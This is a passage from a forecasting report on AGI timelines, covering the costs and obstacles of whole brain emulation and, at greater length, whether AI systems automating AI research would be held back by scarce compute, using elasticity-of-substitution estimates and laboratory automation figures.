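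The worm is hard to simulate because a connectome leaves out so much. When researchers stimulated single neurons and measured the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs, signals often traveled differently than expected from the wiring. Neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread outside the synapses. Up to half of the connections can differ between worms. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a crawling worm also bends so much that software struggles to keep track of its cells.

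The fly results are more encouraging. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the emulation report, and his colleagues simulated more than 127,000 fly neurons using the FlyWire map and very simple rules. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that tasting sugar made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model matched 91% of 164 experimental results, including which neurons a fly needs for feeding and for grooming its antennae.

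That is a lot to get from a wiring diagram and one adjustable number, but feeding and grooming are fairly direct reactions. Unlike real neurons, which are always somewhat active, the simulated ones stay silent until stimulated. The model also can't reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

Another team, led by Janne Lappalainen, built a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system and trained it with standard deep-learning methods to detect motion. Its neurons came to respond like real ones, but not when the researchers changed the wiring or swapped the synapses that excite neurons with those that inhibit them, so the wiring matters a great deal. The experiment shows what the circuit computes but not how a fly's brain learns, because the training method came from AI.

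Models of larger brains still rely on guesswork. The most detailed model of mouse visual cortex in the emulation report simulates about 52,000 neurons in detail. Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, on about 14,000 GPUs at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. They had to estimate the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation was more a test of computers than a model of anyone's brain.

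### What an emulation would cost and when it could arrive

Connectomes have become much cheaper per neuron. In 2025 dollars, the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 for recent zebrafish work. Even at $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion, and mouse and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's.

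In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Schons, who led the emulation report, now thinks it could take about five years and cost $100 million, though later in the same essay he says "low hundreds of millions". He credits new methods that swell brain tissue to about 20 times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can photograph it, and protein labels that can give each neuron its own color, making it easier to trace. He also credits Google's PATHFINDER software, which reduces the human work about 80-fold. That reduction alone would lower Wellcome's total to between $290 million and $560 million, so Schons's higher figure is easier to believe unless the light microscopes also make imaging much cheaper.

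Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a small fish in three to eight years, if someone spends around $100 million on it. If that works, his optimistic estimate is about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take 10 years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

Recording living neurons may be harder than mapping dead ones. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls data the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms, and reports that the ability to collect it has grown roughly fivefold per decade. The largest mouse recordings cover a million neurons twice a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second, fast enough to follow most individual signals, would take 7,000 times as much capacity. At the historical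 rate, that is about 55 years away for a mouse brain and about a century away for a human brain.

Recording every neuron in a living mouse's brain may never be possible, because light can't show single cells more than about 1.5 millimeters deep. Schons's dates therefore assume that researchers will learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry. He calls this approach speculative and thinks too few people are working on it. Small animals are the best place to test this approach, since researchers can map a fish's brain and also record most of its activity.

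Learning is another obstacle. Most emulation estimates assume that the connections stay fixed, as they do in a released language model. The forum memo argues that an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form lasting memories, so it couldn't do a job. To emulate learning, researchers need to know how each type of synapse changes over hours and days. They can't watch these changes happen in a brain, because the methods that give a clear view of synapses destroy it. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes and measuring them at different times. A million measurements could cost $100 million, and 100 million measurements could cost $5–10 billion.

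Computers are less of a problem. Schons estimates that a human emulation would need about 20,000 GPUs, mostly because of the memory required. The memo's estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, so OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run 40 to 170 emulations. Each would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. That is too expensive for most work, but a single working emulation of a capable person would count as AGI.

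### How long each possibility would delay AGI

The delays below compare the expected date with a world in which neuroscientists had already finished the necessary work.

| How AGI arrives | Delay caused by neuroscience | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | None | More computing power and better training are enough |
| A way of learning that the brain uses | Up to about 25 years, since Byrnes puts superintelligence "probably 5–25 years" away | AI researchers don't find it sooner by themselves |
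| Whole brain emulation | About 20–70 years | Everything else fails, and researchers can predict how neurons behave and learn |

The middle row gives the value of a complete explanation of the cortex, which would make the whole search unnecessary. A bigger budget for neuroscience would save much less searching, especially if it went to research on disease or on parts of the brain that have little to do with learning. A connectome might not help much, since it shows the connections at one moment but not the rule that changed them.

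The delay in the last row would be shorter if AI companies took emulation seriously. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. Trying it would cost tens of billions of dollars, about as much as Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its late-2026 rate, so a company that believed nothing else would work could afford it. The company could buy thousands of microscopes, but it would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and prepare the tissue. The memo's estimates for these steps total 7 to 20 months even with superintelligent help, so ordinary researchers would need much longer.

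Researchers are also unlikely to emulate a human brain before they know how it learns. A useful emulation has to learn, so they would first have to measure how synapses change. They could then try the same learning rules in a simpler artificial network, without scanning a human brain or copying all its cells. If that worked, AGI would arrive years before anyone finished an emulation.

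## What changes when AI does the research

Most of the long delays estimated so far in this report come from the need for new ideas, and the estimates assume that people will look for them. AI systems may soon do much of that work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

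If 1,000 times as many researchers could work 1,000 times as fast, a 15-year search for a missing algorithm would end in less than a week. But researchers also need chips for their experiments, and adding AI researchers doesn't provide more chips. How much time AI researchers save therefore depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

### How well labor can replace compute

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a common formula, research output Y depends on compute for experiments, K, and research labor, L:

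Y = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y, K and L all equal 1 today. Giving compute and labor equal weights is a simplification. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L).

If AI multiplies labor by 1,000 while compute stays fixed, an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1) gives an output of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. An elasticity of 1 gives √1,000, or about 32, and an elasticity of 2 (ρ = 0.5) gives (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266.

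| Elasticity | Output with 10x labor | Output with 1,000x labor | Output with unlimited labor | 15-year search with 1,000x labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x | 2x | 7.5 years |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x | 17 months |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | no limit | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.3x | 266x | no limit | 3 weeks |

The last column assumes that the search speeds up as much as research output does. It would speed up less if AI researchers duplicated each other's work or had to wait for training runs, which can take three months or more according to Chan and colleagues. A search that needed one run that long couldn't end in three weeks.

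When AI does the research, the labor also runs on chips, so losing half of all chips would halve both the experiments and the labor. Under the formula, output then halves at every elasticity, so the search takes twice as long. That would add 7.5 years at an elasticity of 0.5 but only three weeks at an elasticity of 2.

### What laboratories' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that minimizes its costs uses more compute per employee. The easier it is to replace people with compute, the more it adds:

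ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here H is the number of employees, w is their wage and r is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They took headcounts from the data company PitchBook, and training compute and chip rental prices from Epoch AI. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites.

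They estimated σ at 2.58. At that elasticity, halving the relative price of compute leads a laboratory to use about six times as much compute per employee. Labor and compute would be strong substitutes, so a thousandfold increase in AI labor would speed up research enormously.

This calculation treats an arithmetic operation as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those models have grown. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that replaces research compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

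The two versions disagree because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. If researchers need operations, this suggests that compute is a good substitute for staff, since laboratories bought more of it as it became cheaper. If researchers need frontier-sized experiments, laboratories spent more on them even as they became more expensive, presumably because extra staff couldn't replace them.

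The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could badly distort the second estimate. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, so a third may be far too low. The error wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

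The higher estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Any value below 1 limits how much research can grow from adding labor alone, but at 0.89 a thousandfold increase in labor still gives about 16 times the research. The lower estimate stays at or below 0.13 in every check. The results therefore depend much more on what counts as an experiment than on the choice of years or prices.

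Small experiments could get around this limit if researchers could use them to learn what works at full size. If a test at a thousandth of the size were good enough, a laboratory could run 1,000 times as many, but that is a one-time gain. If useful tests must always be a thousandth of the frontier size, they need more compute as the frontier grows, and the elasticity doesn't change. To keep gaining, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

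### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

Tom Davidson, who built the later version of Cotra's model, doubts that compute would hold back AI systems doing research for long. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he responds to an Epoch AI argument based on American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. Davidson calculates that this elasticity would limit AI software progress to about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers were added. Other economic estimates of the limit range from 2 to 100 times the present speed.

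Davidson gives several good reasons to distrust these manufacturing estimates. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labor many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey he cites gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one. But the manufacturing estimates could be wrong in either direction, and eight guesses are too few to replace them.

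He adds that substitution gets easier over time, because businesses reorganize to use whatever has become cheap. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize in days or weeks, but they would still have to find out which new way of working produced better models, and that could take several training runs. He also mentions that AIs could in principle work through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning instead of running an experiment, but says this isn't practical. AIs think on chips, so it would use far more compute than the experiment.

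A more important reply is that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. This helps if researchers only need models of a fixed ability, but not if they need frontier-sized experiments, because a better algorithm makes the frontier model more efficient too, and the laboratory can still run only as many frontier-sized experiments as before.

Davidson answers that the number of frontier-sized experiments the world's AI compute could support has already fallen. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. But leading laboratories were also taking a growing share of that supply and hiring many more researchers, and some of the measured algorithmic progress came from using the same inventions at larger scale. The steady progress is therefore only weak evidence that frontier-sized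 experiments don't matter.

His last reply is that AI researchers need only one route to progress that uses little compute. They might design better experiments, stop bad ones early, improve the training data or write better software around an existing model. The MIT comparison of LSTMs and Transformers, which needed only eight old chips, shows that small experiments can reveal something important. But some routes soon reach a limit, since a program that already uses half of a chip's speed can become at most twice as fast.

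Davidson finds it hard to believe that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, he expects limited compute to slow research little until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The earlier table suggests it would slow research sooner, because with 1,000 times the labor, an elasticity of 0.83 gives only a third as much research as an elasticity of 1. He tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that AI researchers could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

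AGI may not require anything so extreme. If present methods are enough and AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, it would take about 2.6 years at the growth rate used earlier. Making algorithmic progress ten times faster would cut that to about 7 months if training compute kept growing 5x a year. Even a twofold speed-up, the most that unlimited labor could achieve at an elasticity of 0.5, would save about 9 months.

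### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

AI researchers could speed up progress once without starting a lasting acceleration. Ideas get harder to find, so each generation of AI has to add enough research effort to make up for that. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. With human labor and compute held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

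return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research, for example, is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort.

Several shortages could weaken the loop. Human labor remains a bottleneck if AI can't do some of the work, such as judging which problems are worth pursuing. At Anthropic, Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Compute for experiments is a bottleneck if ideas have to be tested at large scale, and the chips needed to run the AI systems doing the research could also be in short supply.

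Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect that, after 2028, new internet data will arrive too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can quickly check the answers, but in biology, checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

AI could therefore improve faster at AI research without improving faster at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Models already excel at easily checked tasks such as speeding up small training programs, where Anthropic reports a 52-fold gain. But a system that was superb at improving algorithms and mediocre at running a company or treating patients wouldn't be AGI.

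An acceleration could also fade quickly. Suppose two steps each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Progress would look very fast for a while and then stall at a twofold gain until AI learned to improve the other step.

Cunningham and colleagues checked whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about 3x a year. From the relationship between compute and ECI scores, they calculated that each additional ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

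The actual gain appears to be smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic staff said Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

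Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Their conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If algorithms improve 10x a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which a 9% gain would exceed. But staff probably overestimated how much Claude helped them, and their own productivity is only part of research effort. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, works out to about 4% per point, which is too little in either case.

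Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about progress after full automation. They cite estimates that the return to research is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If it stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But they consider the evidence on compute mixed, and the limited data suggest that this speed-up is impossible if experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

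### More copies and more kinds of work

The calculations above treat AI labor as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per chip.

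Both have to improve fast enough. If AI only gets cheaper to run, research ends up waiting for people to do the tasks AI can't. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work. With α as the share of tasks AI can do, the most that unlimited AI labor could achieve is

maximum research output = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is now the output of human researchers working alone and σ is the elasticity between different research tasks. Tadepalli's main estimate for σ is 0.61. If AI could do half of the tasks, research could speed up at most about sixfold. If it could do 90%, the limit would be about 370-fold.

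Tadepalli compares each kind of improvement with the growth of research labor. A sustained acceleration requires both ratios to exceed 1. AI has become about 2.5 times more efficient each year at a fixed set of tasks, while research staff has grown about 2.4 times a year, which gives a ratio of 1.07 on a logarithmic scale. The ratio for learning new tasks is 3.45, based on METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and on the lengths of METR's tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people can still do.

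Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of them. Tadepalli doesn't regard 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so a result above 1 doesn't show that a laboratory could manage without more chips.

The estimate for new tasks assumes that the hard parts of AI research are longer versions of tasks AI can already do, which Byrnes would dispute. If language models can't invent a new way of learning, people will have to do that work, however long AI's time horizon grows. Compute would hardly matter, since Byrnes thinks toy experiments are enough, but millions of AI researchers might still not bring the missing algorithm any closer.

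### What AI has changed at the laboratories so far

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, it at least collaborated with people on large parts of the task. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, but no area Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

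These figures come from Anthropic's own records, and the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster it gets done. Even if every task Claude leads counted as automated, which is generous because people still supervise it, the speed-up under Tadepalli's formula would be at most a little over twofold, even with unlimited AI labor.

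Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up was lower. In April 2026, it said that doubling overall progress would require AI to help about ten times as much as it did then. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that labor would have to work about 40 times as fast, calls that far too pessimistic, and guesses that five times as fast would be enough.

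With equal weights for labor and compute, Anthropic's estimate implies an elasticity of about 0.5 and Redwood Research's about 0.74. Unlimited labor could never do much more than double research output at 0.5, but it could multiply output about sevenfold at 0.74. Both elasticities could be too low for research alone, because part of overall progress comes from adding chips, which faster research doesn't directly speed up.

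OpenAI appears to value AI labor more and more. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That compute isn't available for experiments, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to choose between more AI researchers and more tests of their ideas. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which AI fully improves itself and only compute limits the pace.

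### How to find out which input is scarce

The elasticity determines which shortage would matter most once AI labor is plentiful:

| Elasticity | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | Compute for experiments, from the start |
| 0.5 | Compute, after research has roughly doubled |
| 0.83 | Compute, but only after a much larger speed-up |
| 1 | No fixed limit from compute, so it depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find |
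| 2 | Tasks AI can't do, the cost of running AI researchers, or data |

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a laboratory randomly gives its teams different amounts of labor and compute. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest using AI labor instead of people, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

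The survey would be cheap, but it would probably reveal little about the elasticity. Doubling labor alone raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41% at 1 and by 46% at 2, and no manager can estimate output precisely enough to tell these apart. With 100 times the labor, output rises 2-fold, 10-fold or 30-fold at the same elasticities, and those differences would be hard to miss. A laboratory could give some teams 10 AI agents and others 1,000, with the same compute for experiments, and compare the improvements they found. Anthropic already runs enough agents to try this.

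The laboratory would also have to learn whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. It could take ideas it has already tested at full size, repeat the tests at a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of that size, and check whether the same ideas come out best. It would need to do this for each new generation of models. If the smallest reliable test stays the same size, AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms without many more chips. But if it grows as fast as the largest training runs, a chip shortage will hold back new algorithms even with millions of AI researchers.
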